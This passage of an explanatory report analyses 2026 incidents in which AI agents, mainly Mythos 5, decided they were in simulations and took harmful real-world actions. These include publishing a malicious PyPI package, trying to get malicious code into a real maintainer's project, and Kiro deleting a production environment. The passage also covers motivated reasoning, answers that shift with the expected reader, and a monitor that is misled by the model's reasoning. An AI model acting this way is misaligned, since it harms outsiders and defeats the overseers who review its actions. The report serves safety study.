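The simpler explanation is that the models were mistaken. They had read a false statement in the prompt, and much of their training was in simulations, so they may assume they are in another one when unsure. A strong initial belief can also lead even a fair-minded observer to explain away individual clues. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each output it sees is three times as likely if the system is real. If the outputs are independent, its confidence that the system is real rises from 1% to 45% after four outputs and to 71% after five.

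Mythos 5 could have honestly believed it was in a simulation even though its run lasted almost 1,900 actions. The outputs weren't independent evidence against that belief, because a good enough simulation would make all of them look real. A model convinced that it was in one would therefore learn almost nothing from any of them. It would resemble an overconfident Kalman filter, which rejects good measurements without any motive.

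Some of the results are hard to explain as a mistake alone. Mythos 5 admitted a possible real-world impact in up to 88% of answers shortly after it committed to the PyPI plan, but in only about 15% by its 250th action and almost never when it published the package. It grew more confident that it was in a simulation even as evidence against this accumulated. It also admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. The difference is modest, but honest answers should not vary with who will read them.

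Anthropic compared the released version of Mythos 5 with another that branched from the same point in training but received more exercises in respecting boundaries. These included impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the version with more exercises averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. If practice in accepting failure reduced the bias, pressure to finish was probably part of the problem. But the extra exercises covered other things too, so this evidence is only suggestive.

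The evidence for a motive is still indirect. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading, and found only weak hints of unspoken doubt when it tried to read the model's internal state. The momentum effect also suggests a more mundane cause, which is that the model continues the pattern of its own recent text. A simple mistake explains Opus 4.7's behavior fairly well. It can also explain how Mythos 5's run began, but not why the model continued at the same rate after writing that the target might be real.

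### A second investigation, by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had a similar incident in its own tests in July 2026. This time the testers had allowed internet access deliberately, not through a misconfiguration. UK AISI ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent acted against real people or organizations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project and treated the project's maintainer, a real person, as a character in the exercise. The attempt did no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

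During long tasks, software periodically replaces the model's record of its work with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited one such summary to add evidence that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue in a simulated environment.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample. A further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. In Anthropic's experiment, a single explicit line had always blocked the original route. One likely reason for the difference is that Anthropic put its line in the latest output, while the British researchers put theirs in a summary of past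 work, where the momentum effect would weaken it.

Järviniemi and colleagues also conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning". For example, the model inferred from an instruction file for AI coding assistants that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human developers use such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers identified supported the view that the situation was simulated. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer really was a person, so invalid arguments would tend to support the false view anyway. The researchers also found that Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Claude models did. This is stronger evidence, because a lack of ability does not explain the difference.

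The same reasoning can mislead a monitor. Anthropic ran the record of the PyPI incident through software it uses to review its models' past activity. The software flagged about 1% of the actions when the record included the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it included only the instructions, actions and results. Hitomi's check of the Sun's direction had a similar weakness, since it relied on the estimate it was supposed to test.

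### How often models repeat the behaviour

A handful of incidents cannot show how common this behaviour is, so Anthropic and UK AISI each built simulations of them. In Anthropic's simulation, the only solution to the exercise was outside the permitted systems, and researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful act, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person. UK AISI used 100 scenarios and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

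| Model | Severely harmful act, Anthropic's test | Attempted delivery, UK AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 did worst in both, but the large differences between the columns show how much the rates depend on the test. Anthropic warns that its figures of about 80% and 30% are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also doesn't know how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions arise in ordinary use. The models were right when they concluded that they were in a simulation, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only after saying that they were in one.

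The lower rates for newer models don't necessarily mean better judgement. Järviniemi and colleagues found that those models were much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, which could by itself make them behave better. The problem isn't confined to Claude, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of samples. That figure is hard to interpret, because the model stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

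### Two incidents at Amazon

Agents have also been involved in disruptions during ordinary engineering work, though the public accounts are much less detailed. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon engineers had let Kiro, the company's coding agent, change a system in December 2025. The agent reportedly decided to delete and recreate the environment, which interrupted a service for 13 hours. Amazon denied that AI was the cause and blamed user error, specifically access permissions that were broader than intended.

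The two accounts are compatible. Wide permissions explain how the agent could delete the environment, but not why it chose to. Neither account includes Kiro's diagnosis of the system. It may have misdiagnosed a fault, or diagnosed it correctly and picked a needlessly drastic remedy. Nothing in the reports suggests that it repeated or enlarged its actions because a problem persisted, so the incident is not evidence of escalation.

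In another case reported in 2026, an engineer at Amazon followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Like the delayed program in the DynamoDB outage, the agent relied on information that had once been current. But the agent only gave advice, and the engineer took the action. The reports do not establish that the agent was diagnosing a failure, and they describe no escalating actions.
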